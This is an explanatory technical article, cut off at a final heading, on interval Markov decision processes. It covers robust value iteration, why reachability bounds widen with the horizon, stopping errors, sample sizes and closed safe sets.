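# Why reachability bounds from interval Markov decision processes widen over long horizons, and what narrows them

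## What does an interval MDP guarantee, and how is the guarantee computed?

An interval Markov decision process, or interval MDP, is a model of a system that moves at random from state to state, where the modeller can give only a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. Engineers and computer scientists use these models to bound the probability that a system fails or reaches a goal. The analysis returns a lower and an upper bound on that probability, and the true value lies between them as long as every true transition probability lies within its limits.

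The width is the upper bound minus the lower bound. Over many steps, it can grow until the bounds are vacuous, meaning that they rule out almost nothing, as when a failure probability is bounded only between 0 and 0.99.

Givan, Leach and Dean (2000), in *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, introduced the model as a set of ordinary MDPs that share states and actions and differ only within the stated limits. Much of the later theory treats interval MDPs as a special case of robust MDPs, in which the unknown probabilities may lie in sets of other shapes.

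### Markov chains, policies and reachability

A Markov chain is a finite set of states with a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on the path that led to it. For example, a machine that breaks with probability 0.01 each day, and then stays broken, is a Markov chain with two states.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choices to a Markov chain. In each state, a controller picks an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. For example, a worn machine might break with probability 0.05 at full speed and 0.02 at half speed. A policy is a rule for picking actions, which may depend on the current state alone, or also on the time or the whole history. Under a fixed policy, the MDP becomes a Markov chain.

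The reachability probability is the chance that the system enters a given set of states $G$, such as "broken" or "arrived", within $K$ steps. The number $K$ is the horizon, and it may be infinite. The machine above breaks within 100 days with probability $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 0.63. Over an infinite horizon it breaks with probability 1.

The safety probability, which is the probability of never reaching $G$, equals 1 minus the reachability probability, so bounds on one give bounds on the other. For example, an upper bound of 0.1 on the probability of reaching $G$ gives a lower bound of 0.9 on safety. The highest safety probability that any policy achieves is 1 minus the lowest reachability probability, as Haddad and Monmege (2016) note in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*.

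### Limits in place of probabilities

In an interval MDP every transition from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$ carries a lower limit $\underline P(s,a,s')$ and an upper limit $\overline P(s,a,s')$. The next-state distributions that respect these limits form the credal set at that state and action:

$$\mathcal P(s,a)=\Big\{p:\ \underline P(s,a,s')\le p(s')\le \overline P(s,a,s')\ \text{for every } s',\quad \sum_{s'}p(s')=1\Big\}.$$

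The set of allowed distributions is a polytope, a convex body with flat sides. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) requires the lower limits at each state and action to sum to at most 1 and the upper limits to at least 1, because otherwise no distribution would fit.

A complete transition model consists of one distribution from each credal set. The uncertainty set, which contains all the models considered possible, is therefore a Cartesian product, $\mathcal P=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal P(s,a)$. Such a set is called rectangular because the choice of distribution at one state and action doesn't restrict the choice at any other. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, gives a contrasting example in which a single unknown number between 0.1 and 0.4 governs transitions out of two different states.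 Fixing the number for one state also fixes it for the other, so the set is linked, not rectangular.

It helps to picture the bounds as the outcome of a game against an imagined opponent, the adversary, also called nature, who picks the worst transition probabilities that the uncertainty set allows. If $G$ stands for failure, the upper bound for a policy $\pi$ comes from an adversary who makes failure as likely as possible. The lower bound comes from the same figure with the opposite aim:

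$$\underline V=\inf_{P}\ \Pr\nolimits^{\pi,P}[\text{reach } G \text{ within } K \text{ steps}],\qquad \overline V=\sup_{P}\ \Pr\nolimits^{\pi,P}[\text{reach } G \text{ within } K \text{ steps}].$$

Here $P$ ranges over every choice the adversary may make. A static adversary fixes the transition probabilities once, while a dynamic one may choose new ones at every step. The standard computation allows for a dynamic adversary.

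If the policy is not yet fixed, the computation also optimises over the controller's choices. *IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024), a software package for these models, lets the user combine a maximising or minimising controller with an optimistic or pessimistic adversary. A designer who wants a robot to arrive would usually maximise the pessimistic probability of arrival. Finding the width of the guarantee for that policy then takes one more computation, with the policy held fixed and an optimistic adversary.

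A lower limit of zero lets the adversary delete a transition. Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP stable if every transition has either a positive lower limit or an upper limit of zero, and unstable otherwise. In a stable model, the adversary can change how likely transitions are but not which ones are possible. Suilen and colleagues include stability in their definition because infinite-horizon questions often depend on whether a path to the target exists.

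### Where the limits come from

Many intervals are confidence intervals. An engineer runs the system or a simulator, counts how often action $a$ in state $s$ led to each successor, and computes a range that is very likely to contain the true probability. For example, 400 heads in 1,000 coin tosses suggest that the chance of heads lies in $[0.3, 0.5]$ (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026). *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, the source of that example, describes the usual procedure as a loop in which the engineer samples the system, infers an interval MDP from the counts, solves it for a lower and an upper bound, and takes more samples if the bounds are too far apart.

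The guarantee requires all the intervals to contain their true probabilities at once, so each interval must be wider than it would need to be on its own. Hoeffding's inequality, which is standard but rather conservative, gives a half-width of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ for $n$ samples and an error probability of $\delta$. With 1,000 samples and $\delta=0.05$, the half-width is about 0.043. For 95% confidence in all the intervals of a model with 10,000 uncertain transitions, the simplest method is to divide $\delta$ by 10,000, which raises the half-width to about 0.080. Halving an interval's width at the same confidence takes four times as many samples.

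An interval that is valid for a sample size chosen in advance may not be valid when the sample size depends on the data. An engineer who runs this loop, recomputing 95% intervals after every batch and stopping when the answer looks tight enough, therefore has less than 95% confidence in the final answer. Kueffner and colleagues find this mistake in most earlier work on the method. They instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that holds at all sample sizes simultaneously, and their implementation needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art.

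Sampling cannot rule out a transition that has never been observed. If every observed toss of a coin lands tails, the coin may still have a tiny chance of heads. Over an infinite horizon, heads eventually appears with probability 1 if that chance is positive and 0 if it is zero. Infinite-horizon guarantees based on samples therefore require knowledge from outside the data, either of which successors are possible or of a positive lower bound on every non-zero transition probability.

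Intervals can also come from grouping many states into one, rather than from sampling. A drone's position and speed vary continuously, so to get a finite model the engineer divides the possible positions and speeds into cells and treats each cell as one state. The chance of moving from one cell to the next depends on where in the cell the drone is. If it is 0.2 from one edge and 0.6 from the other, the interval must run from 0.2 to 0.6, even when the engineer knows the drone's physics perfectly. The engineer can narrow this interval by using smaller cells, but not by recording more flights. Merging similar states of a large finite model produces intervals in the same way. In practice, intervals often come from both sampling and grouping, and Bahmani and colleagues describe models whose limits rest partly on data and partly on smoothness assumptions, such as a cap on how much the dynamics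 can change between nearby points.

The bounds on reachability hold whenever the intervals contain the true transition probabilities. Rounding to cells can produce intervals that are certain to contain them, and the bounds are then certain too. If the intervals contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the bounds also hold with 95% confidence.

### Robust value iteration

The standard algorithm works backwards from the end of the horizon. Let $\overline V_k(s)$ be the highest probability, over everything the adversary may do, of reaching $G$ from state $s$ within $k$ steps. With no steps left the answer is obvious:

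$$\overline V_0(s)=1 \text{ if } s\in G,\qquad \overline V_0(s)=0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

With $k$ steps left, a state in $G$ keeps the value 1. At any other state the policy prescribes an action $a$, the adversary picks a distribution from the credal set, and the system moves to a successor with $k-1$ steps left:

$$\overline V_k(s)=\max_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\overline V_{k-1}(s').$$

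After $K$ rounds, the value at the starting state is the upper bound. A separate run with a minimum in place of the maximum gives the lower bound $\underline V_k$. If the policy is not fixed, each round also takes the best action at each state, a procedure called robust value iteration.

The only step that an ordinary MDP does not need is the maximisation over $p$, which the literature calls the inner problem. It is a linear program, but a simple procedure solves it without a general solver. The procedure sorts the successors by their current value, highest first, and assigns each one its lower limit. It then distributes the remaining probability mass, which is 1 minus the sum of the lower limits, in the sorted order, raising each successor to its upper limit before moving to the next, until no mass is left. The minimum is computed the same way with the order reversed.

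Suppose a state has three successors, $x$, $y$ and $z$, from which the probabilities of failing in the remaining steps are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, respectively. The lower limits on the transition probabilities sum to 0.65, so a probability of 0.35 remains to be distributed among the successors.

| Successor | Value | Limits | Probability chosen to maximise failure | Probability chosen to minimise failure |
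|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.1 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| $y$ | 0.4 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| $z$ | 0.9 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The maximising adversary first raises the probability of $z$, the most dangerous successor, by 0.15 to its upper limit of 0.20. It adds the remaining 0.20 to $y$, which reaches 0.30, still below its upper limit, so $x$ stays at 0.50. The updated value is $0.5\times0.1+0.3\times0.4+0.2\times0.9=0.35$. The minimising adversary first adds 0.30 to $x$, then the last 0.05 to $y$, which gives $0.8\times0.1+0.15\times0.4+0.05\times0.9=0.185$.

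Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the successors cannot all take their upper limits at once. Setting them all to those limits would give 0.42, which no distribution in the credal set attains. In a longer calculation, the successors would also have different values in the two runs, because each run carries forward its own results.

Assigning mass greedily is optimal because any other feasible distribution leaves some successor below its upper limit while another, with an equal or lower value, is above its lower limit. Moving mass from the second to the first raises the sum or, if their values are equal, leaves it unchanged. Repeating such moves leads to the greedy solution.

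*Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (Dean, Givan and Leach, 1997) gives an early form of the algorithm. This version sorts the states by their current value estimates, uses that order to select an extreme MDP from the set, runs one round of ordinary value iteration on it, and repeats. The order depends only on the value estimates, so each round needs just one sort for all states and actions.

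### Why the recursion is exact, fast and sound

The recursion takes the adversary's worst choice at each state separately, without checking that choices at different states are compatible. This is valid for a rectangular set, in which any combination of choices from the credal sets is permitted. Iyengar proved in *Robust dynamic programming* (2002 report, 2005 journal article) that the backward recursion gives the true worst case under this condition. In his formulation, the adversary's choice at one state, action and time does not restrict any later choice, so the minimisation over a whole sequence of steps splits into one minimisation per step.

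Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) independently developed the same recursion in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. In their 2003 conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, they reported that the robust algorithm has comparable worst-case complexity to the ordinary one when the credal sets are defined by a statistical distance instead of intervals. Iyengar credits them with the first efficient computations for sets built from confidence regions. He also objects that their early report did not prove that the recursion yields the robust value, and that any such proof needs some form of rectangularity.

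*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains the computation intuitively by treating the adversary's problem as an MDP. Once the controller's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP whose "actions" at each state are the transition distributions permitted there. Backward recursion can solve an ordinary MDP because a policy may choose its action at each state independently, and rectangularity gives the adversary the same freedom. On a linked set, where the same unknown probability applies at two states, the recursion would let the adversary use 0.1 at one state and 0.4 at the other. The bound would still be valid but might be wider than the linked set warrants.

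The computation is fast because it solves many small problems instead of one large one. Listing the corners of each credal set, where the adversary's best choices always lie, quickly becomes impractical as the number of successors grows. Suppose there are 21 successors, each with a probability between 0.5/21 and 1.5/21. By a formula from Bahmani and colleagues, this credal set has $21\binom{20}{10}$ corners, almost 3.9 million. The greedy procedure sorts the 21 successors and goes through the list once.

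Mathiesen and colleagues timed a 200-step query on 35 models from the literature, the larger ones with tens of millions of transitions. The most demanding model took 1,235 seconds in PRISM, a widely used verification tool, and 372 seconds in their own package, which took 30 seconds when run on a graphics card. Long horizons are therefore practical to compute, and the main difficulty is that the bounds widen.

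The bounds are sound under weaker assumptions than exactness requires. Take any model $P$ in the uncertainty set, and let $W_k(s)$ be its probability of reaching $G$ within $k$ steps. Then $\underline V_k(s)\le W_k(s)\le\overline V_k(s)$ for every state $s$ and every $k$, by induction on $k$. With no steps left, all three are equal. Suppose the inequalities hold for $k-1$ steps. For the upper bound, the adversary maximises the average of $\overline V_{k-1}$ over a credal set that contains $P$'s own distribution, so the maximum is at least the average under that distribution. That average is at least $W_k(s)$, because $\overline V_{k-1}$ is at least $W_{k-1}$ at every successor. The same argument, with minimisation and the inequalities reversed, proves the lower bound.

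In the example above, the distribution $(0.65, 0.25, 0.10)$ satisfies all the limits and gives a failure probability of 0.255, which is between 0.185 and 0.35, as it must be. The argument doesn't require $P$ to stay the same from one step to the next, so the bounds also cover systems whose transition probabilities drift within the limits. The bounds don't show where between them the true probability lies, and they give no reason to favor the midpoint or the value from the nominal model, the best-estimate model around which an engineer may have built the intervals.

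### Numerical error and width

For a finite horizon, the recursion stops after exactly $K$ rounds, and the computed numbers equal the bounds up to rounding error. For an infinite horizon, the recursion could go on forever, so the analyst has to stop it at some point. The difference between the computed number and the bound it is approaching is then a numerical error, which is easy to confuse with the width.

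For example, a system might fail at each step with a probability between 0.01 and 0.03, succeed with a probability between 0.07 and 0.09, and otherwise, with probability exactly 0.9, try again. Over an infinite horizon, its failure probability is the per-step failure probability divided by 0.1, so the bounds are 0.1 and 0.3 and the width is 0.2. Ten rounds of robust value iteration give 0.065 for the lower bound and 0.195 for the upper. The 0.065 is a valid but loose lower bound, but 0.195 is not a valid upper bound because a model in the set fails with probability 0.3. Iteration that starts from zero approaches both bounds from below, so stopping early can give an upper bound that is too low.

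Proving that the iteration converges for reachability took separate work, because Givan and colleagues used discounted rewards, which count for less the later they arrive. With a discount factor of 0.95, each round shrinks any error by at least 5%, so less than 1% of it remains after 100 rounds. Reachability has no discount, since a failure at step 500 is as bad as one at step 5, so this argument does not apply.

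In *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) closed the gap by treating reachability as a reward of 1 that the system receives once, on entering the target. The system then moves to a terminal state that gives no reward. Because all rewards are non-negative and total at most 1, the values computed from zero never decrease, and Wu and Koutsoukos prove that these values converge to the correct bounds.

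Their further theorem, that the number of rounds is polynomial in the size of the model, is hard to reconcile with the simple example of tossing a fair coin until 20 heads come up in a row. The chain has 21 states and reaches the run of heads with probability 1, but the computed value at the start takes about 1.45 million rounds to reach one half. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, accept that the number of rounds can be exponential, though far fewer are usually enough.

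The most common stopping rule fails on the same chain. It ends the computation when no value changes by more than a small tolerance in one round. With a tolerance of one in a million, the computation stops after round 20, when the starting state has a value just under one in a million instead of the correct value of 1. Every probability in this chain is known exactly, so the width is zero and the error is entirely numerical. Meggendorfer and colleagues found stopping rules without guarantees in PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl.

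A reliable method, which Haddad and Monmege call interval iteration, runs one sequence up from 0 and a second down from 1, and stops when the two are close. "Interval" here refers to the bracket the two sequences form around the value being computed, not to uncertain transition probabilities. For the upper bound in the small example, the bracket is 0.195 to 0.544 after ten rounds and 0.29999 to 0.30002 after a hundred.

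The sequence of upper bounds can stop above the true value. If a controller trying to reach the target can also wait in a state, the recursion assigns waiting that state's current value, which starts at 1, so the bound never falls. The fix is to find the groups of states in which the controller can stay forever and merge each into a single state without the option to stay. Meggendorfer and colleagues extend this fix to robust MDPs in which the adversary cannot add or delete transitions. When lower limits of zero allow deletion, the adversary can trap the controller in part of such a group, which makes the analysis harder.

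Haddad and Monmege also bound how long their method takes. Let $\eta$ be the smallest positive transition probability, and suppose that, after the merging, the system always has some chance of reaching an outcome within $I$ steps. The chance that it is still undecided after $nI$ steps is then at most $(1-\eta^I)^n$. This bound shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, but sometimes very slowly, as with the coin. Better algorithms can be much faster. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) describes a Markov chain on which iteration from both sides needs 682 rounds for a precision of one in a million, while a method that also estimates what happens after the last computed step needs only one round.

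None of this narrows the bounds. In the small example, they would stay at 0.1 and 0.3 after a million more rounds, because the set contains a model that fails with probability 0.1 and another that fails with probability 0.3. To narrow them, the engineer has to remove models from the set by collecting more samples, using finer cells, or adding some fact about the system that the separate intervals leave out.

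## How do the bounds move as the horizon grows?

The simplest model in which the horizon matters is the two-state machine described earlier, with an interval in place of its known failure probability. If a safe system fails at each step with a probability somewhere between $\ell$ and $u$, and then stays failed, the bounds on the probability of failing within $K$ steps are

$$\underline V = 1-(1-\ell)^K,\qquad \overline V = 1-(1-u)^K.$$

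### A leak that may not exist

An engineer who sees no failures in 3,000 one-step trials can't conclude that failure is impossible. If the true failure probability were 0.001 per step, all 3,000 trials would succeed about 5% of the time, because $0.999^{3000}\approx0.05$. With 95% confidence, the failure probability per step lies between $\ell=0$ and $u=0.001$.

Even with limits this close together, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 0.095 over 100 steps, 0.63 over 1,000 and 0.993 over 5,000, while the lower bound stays at 0. By 5,000 steps the bounds are vacuous. They are this wide because the set contains both a system that never fails and one that fails on average once in 1,000 steps, and the probabilities that these systems fail within 5,000 steps are 0 and 0.993. The width is not an error in the computation.

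The engineer can work out in advance how many trials a given horizon requires. If $n$ trials produce no failures, the upper limit at error probability $\delta$ solves $(1-u)^n=\delta$, and substituting it into the upper bound gives

$$\overline V=1-(1-u)^K=1-\delta^{K/n}.$$

To bring this down to a target $\beta$, the engineer needs

$$n=K\,\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\big(1/(1-\beta)\big)}$$

trials without a failure. At 95% confidence, that comes to about $4.3K$ trials for an upper bound of 0.5, $28K$ for 0.1 and $298K$ for 0.01. For a horizon of 1,000 steps and a target of 0.1, the engineer needs about 28,400 clean trials, or about 45,000 if one of them ends in failure.

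One run over the full horizon uses $K$ trials, so $28K$ trials amount to about 28 runs without a failure. The engineer would need the same number of runs to show, without any model, that a run fails with probability at most 0.1, so the Markov model doesn't reduce the data needed in this example. It can do so in systems where the dangerous states are rare, because the engineer can start trials in those states instead of waiting for ordinary runs to reach them. After only one full run without a failure, $n=K$ and the upper bound is $1-\delta$, or 0.95.

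The number of trials needed also depends on the choice of interval. The interval from the one-sided Hoeffding inequality does not narrow when failures are rare, so it would require about 135 million clean trials for the same target of 0.1 over 1,000 steps. That number grows with the square of the horizon, reaching about 13.5 billion for 10,000 steps.

In a larger model, the system may move among 10,000 safe states, each with its own unknown failure probability. Dividing $\delta$ by 10,000, so that all the limits hold at once, raises the requirement from $28K$ to about $116K$ trials per state. This is only a fourfold increase, but the total across all states is more than a billion trials for a horizon of 1,000.

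### A leak that certainly exists

Now suppose the engineer knows that the system fails with probability at least 0.0001 per step, perhaps because some failures have occurred. The upper limit is still 0.001.

| Horizon $K$ | Upper bound | Lower bound if $\ell=0$ | Lower bound if $\ell=0.0001$ | Width if $\ell=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.537 |
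| 2,560 | 0.923 | 0 | 0.226 | 0.697 |
| 5,000 | 0.993 | 0 | 0.393 | 0.600 |
| 20,000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.865 | 0.135 |
| 50,000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

The width now peaks at about 0.70, near 2,560 steps, and then shrinks as both bounds approach 1. Setting the derivative of $(1-\ell)^K-(1-u)^K$ to zero gives the position of the peak, which for small limits is close to

$$K^*\approx\frac{\ln(u/\ell)}{u-\ell}.$$

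The height of the peak depends almost entirely on the ratio $r=u/\ell$ and is about $r^{-1/(r-1)}(1-1/r)$. This is 0.25 when the upper limit is twice the lower one, 0.70 when it is ten times the lower one, and 0.95 when it is a hundred times the lower one. Dividing both limits by ten therefore moves the peak to a horizon ten times as long but doesn't lower it. To lower it, the engineer has to estimate the failure rate with greater relative precision.

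With $\ell=0$, the width rises towards 1 and never falls, so the bounds remain vacuous at every longer horizon. With $\ell=0.0001$, the bounds become informative again, but they show that the system will almost certainly fail. By 50,000 steps every model in the set has almost certainly failed, so the width of 0.007 doesn't show that the engineer understands the system well.

In other systems the width levels off between 0 and 1. For the earlier system that retries with probability 0.9, the width is $0.2\,(1-0.9^K)$, which never exceeds 0.2 because the system has almost certainly either failed or succeeded after a while.

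### A general limit on the width

In any model, the bounds can separate only up to a certain rate, which depends on total variation distance. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of successors. For example, the distributions $(0.50, 0.30, 0.20)$ and $(0.80, 0.15, 0.05)$ are 0.30 apart, because they differ by 0.30 on the first successor and by no more than that on any other set.

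Suppose that at every state and action, any two distributions in the credal set are at most $\varepsilon$ apart. Then, for any fixed policy,

$$\overline V-\underline V\ \le\ 1-(1-\varepsilon)^K\ \le\ K\varepsilon.$$

Suppose two copies of the system start in the same state and follow the same policy, but one faces the adversary that maximises the probability of failure and the other faces the adversary that minimises it. As long as the copies are in the same state with the same history, their next-state distributions are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, so we can draw the two next states jointly so that they coincide with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The copies therefore follow the same path for all $K$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^K$. Copies on the same path either both fail or both survive, so their failure probabilities differ by at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^K$.

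Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved a more general result that also covers states that behave almost alike, in systems with infinitely many states. They also showed that no smaller limit holds for all systems. Their example is the leak with $\ell=0$, where the width equals $1-(1-u)^K$ exactly. For the leak with $\ell=0.0001$, the limit after 2,560 steps is 0.90, but the true width is 0.70.

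Bian and Abate also interpret the limit in terms of how well an observer can tell two models apart. Suppose a fair coin picks one of the models, and the observer watches one run of $K$ steps and guesses which model produced it. If the probabilities the models assign to any set of runs differ by at most $f$, the guess is right with probability at most $\tfrac12+\tfrac12 f$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $K=1{,}000$, $f$ is at most 0.632, so the observer is right at most 82% of the time. If two models are almost indistinguishable over a run of $K$ steps, their failure probabilities over that horizon are therefore close.

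The limit can still be very loose for a particular system, as a small weather model in the same paper shows. The model tracks rain and humidity at a resort, and Bian and Abate divided the humidity scale into 1,000 cells. They computed a probability of 0.3654 for two consecutive rainy days within three days, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.003. The exact answer is 0.3658, so the true error was about a seventh of that bound. With the same one-step error of 0.001, the error bound for an event within a year would be about 0.31.

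The distance $\varepsilon$ is often much larger than the width of any single interval. In the earlier example with 21 successors, every interval is 1/21 wide, or less than 0.05. One allowed distribution gives the first ten successors their upper endpoints and the last ten their lower endpoints, and another does the reverse. These distributions are 10/21 apart, or about 0.48, so the limit is 0.73 after two steps.

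In the worst case, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the bounds can be vacuous after a single step. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) constructs such a case, in which a finite model of a continuous system allows the probability of reaching the goal in one step to be either 0 or 1. This comes from grouping states, so a shorter horizon would not help.

### Error allowances for continuous systems

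Engineers often approximate a continuous system by a single Markov chain without intervals, then add an allowance for the error. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this approach from using finite models, such as interval MDPs, whose own results bound the true probability from below or above.

The allowances usually grow in proportion to the horizon. *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) describes earlier methods whose error is at most $\lambda K$, where $\lambda$ depends on how finely the engineer divides the state space. This has the same form as $K\varepsilon$ above. Halving $\lambda$ doubles the horizon the engineer can cover with a given allowance.

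The growth isn't always linear. Soudjani and Abate (2015), in *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process*, multiply a one-step error by the factor

$$1+M+M^2+\dots+M^{K-1},$$

where $M$ is a constant that depends on the system and the method. The factor equals $K$ if $M=1$, levels off at $1/(1-M)$ if $M<1$ and grows geometrically if $M>1$. In a backward computation, which resembles value iteration, $M$ is the highest probability of staying in the safe region for one more step, so it never exceeds 1. A forward computation follows the distribution of the state through time. There, $M$ measures how strongly the dynamics concentrate probability in one place, and it can exceed 1.

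Soudjani and Abate tested both methods on a one-dimensional system that has to stay between 0 and 1 for ten steps. Each step multiplies the state by a constant $a$ and adds Gaussian noise. With about 14,000 cells, the allowances were as follows.

| System | Forward allowance | Backward allowance |
|---|---|---|
| $a=1.2$ (the state tends to move away from 0) | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| $a=0.8$ (the state tends to move towards 0) | 0.056 | 0.014 |

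These formulas also give the allowances for longer horizons with the same cells. For $a=0.8$, the forward allowance exceeds 1 after 23 steps and so guarantees nothing. For $a=1.2$, the backward allowance reaches 1 after about 490 steps, while the forward allowance never rises above 0.011. This small forward allowance is less impressive than it looks, because the answer becomes precise only as the system becomes almost certain to fail, as with the leak that certainly exists. When $M<1$ in the forward method, the probability of still being in the safe region also shrinks to zero.

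The true errors were probably much smaller than the allowances, because the two methods gave answers that differed by only about one in a million. Both methods used the same cells, though, so their agreement doesn't prove that either is accurate.

*Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Zacchia Lun, Wheatley and colleagues, 2018) keeps the grouping of states fixed but replaces each group's representative state with the best choice from an interval of transition probabilities. This never increases the one-step error and can reduce it. The error carried forward over time is also smaller, but it still accumulates with the horizon.

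### What an infinite horizon does to small errors

As $K$ goes to infinity, the bound $1-(1-\varepsilon)^K$ goes to 1 for any positive $\varepsilon$. Tkachev and Abate show that a better proof could not avoid this, because an arbitrarily small change to a model can turn near-certain safety into certain failure.

Their construction starts from any system that, from at least one state, has a positive chance of staying safe forever. They change its transition rule $P$ to

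$$P^\delta=(1-\delta)\,P+\delta\,\nu,$$

where $\nu$ is a fixed distribution that puts some probability $v>0$ on failure. The new system behaves like the old one with probability $1-\delta$ at each step, and otherwise draws its next state from $\nu$. The two transition rules are at most $\delta$ apart in total variation. However, the new system fails with probability at least $\delta v$ at every step, so it survives $K$ steps with probability at most $(1-\delta v)^K$, which tends to zero. Tkachev and Abate also prove that the original system must have states from which its chance of staying safe is as close to 1 as one likes. The largest difference between the two safety probabilities is therefore 1, however small $\delta$ is.

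Over a finite horizon, the same change has little effect. If $\delta$ is one in a million, it alters the probability of any event within 1,000 steps by at most 0.001. The effect becomes large only at horizons of about a million steps.

Tkachev and Abate point out that a negligible change to a transition rule fitted only to measurements can remove every bounded region that the system never leaves. Knowledge from outside the data is therefore needed for continuous systems too.

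### A test for positive safety

In a finite interval MDP under a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, the worst-case probability of staying safe forever is zero if the system cannot reach a closed set of safe states. A set is closed if no model in the uncertainty set allows the system to leave it. Checking whether the system can reach such a set is a simple test that finds many of the cases where the worst-case probability is zero.

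The proof starts with all the safe states and removes every state from which some allowed distribution gives a positive probability of failing. It then removes every state from which some allowed distribution gives a positive probability of moving to a state already removed, and repeats this step until nothing changes. The remaining states form the largest closed set of safe states, which may be empty.

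Suppose the system starts in a safe state from which it can't reach this set under any allowed model. Then every safe state it can visit is crossed out. At each of these states, let the adversary use the distribution that justified crossing it out. The system then has a positive probability of moving either to failure or to a state crossed out in an earlier round. These moves lead to failure in at most $m$ steps, where $m$ is the number of safe states. Let $c>0$ be the smallest probability of any of these paths. Whenever the system is still safe, it fails within the next $m$ steps with probability at least $c$. It therefore stays safe through $j$ blocks of $m$ steps with probability at most $(1-c)^j$. This tends to zero as $j$ grows, so the worst-case probability of staying safe forever is zero.

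Passing the test is not always enough. If a lower limit of zero lets the adversary delete the path to the closed set, the adversary may be able to send the system straight to failure instead. This cannot happen in a stable model, because the system reaches the closed set with probability at least the product of the positive lower limits along some path, so the test gives the exact answer. The procedure also works when the controller can still choose actions. A state then stays on the list as long as at least one action is certain to keep the system in listed states.

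The test depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. The leak with $\ell=0$ fails it whether $u$ is 0.001 or one in a billion, because in both cases the system can leave the safe state under some model. Adding a "parked" state, from which failure is impossible, creates a closed set. If the system parks with probability at least 0.01 at each step and $u=0.001$, the worst-case probability of ever failing is $0.001/(0.001+0.01)$, or about 0.09, compared with 0.993 within 5,000 steps when the system can't park.

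Closed sets play the same role in continuous systems. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves that some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if there is a non-empty set of safe states that the system almost surely never leaves. *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (2025) treats long-run safety as the probability of eventually reaching the safe states where the process stays.

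Closed sets are harder to find in continuous systems than in finite ones. For a finite Markov chain, Tkachev and Abate cite an algorithm that finds the largest closed set in time proportional to the square of the number of states. They know of no general automatic procedure for continuous systems. If the engineer knows the transition rule only approximately, Tkachev and Abate's method can sometimes prove that a region contains no closed set, but it can't prove that the region contains one.

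The probability of staying in a region forever can be zero even when the engineer knows the system perfectly. Tkachev and Abate give the example of a one-dimensional system with Gaussian noise of the same strength everywhere. Every step has a small chance of carrying the system out of any bounded region, so no such region contains a closed set. The system therefore eventually leaves the region with probability 1, even if the noise is so weak that this takes an extremely long time. A finite horizon is more useful for such a system because it distinguishes a failure expected next week from one expected in a billion years.

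### How long the outcome stays open

Even over an infinite horizon, the width may stay small if the system settles its fate quickly. Let $N$ be the number of steps until the system either reaches the target or enters a state from which no model can reach it. If $N$ has a finite average under the maximising adversary, then

$$\overline V-\underline V\ \le\ \varepsilon\,\mathbb E[N].$$

This follows from comparing the two adversaries over one step. Let $\overline p$ and $\underline p$ be the distributions they choose at state $s$, and let $D(s)$ be the width there. Then

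$$D(s)=\sum_{s'}\overline p(s')\,D(s')+\sum_{s'}\big(\overline p(s')-\underline p(s')\big)\,\underline V(s').$$

The second sum is at most $\varepsilon$ because all the values lie between 0 and 1. Each step therefore adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the width, and steps after the outcome is settled add nothing.

Spork, Baier and colleagues prove a version of this result for two nearly equivalent states of a Markov chain in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024). They credit it to earlier work by Haesaert and colleagues and show that no smaller bound holds in general. The system that retries with probability 0.9 also attains the bound exactly. Its two extreme distributions are 0.02 apart and it takes ten steps on average to fail or succeed, so the width is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2.

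The definition of $N$ has to include the states from which the target can't be reached. Spork and colleagues describe three states whose one-step behavior differs by at most $\varepsilon$ but whose probabilities of reaching the target are 0, 1/2 and 1. Differences this large are possible when one state can reach the target by a very unlikely transition and another can't reach it at all.

Discounting limits the error in a similar way, by acting like a fixed chance of stopping at each step. However, *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel, 2024) shows that the usual error bounds become vacuous for large discount factors. Rapid mixing, in which the starting state soon has little effect, can also limit the error in long-run averages.

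### Growth with distance

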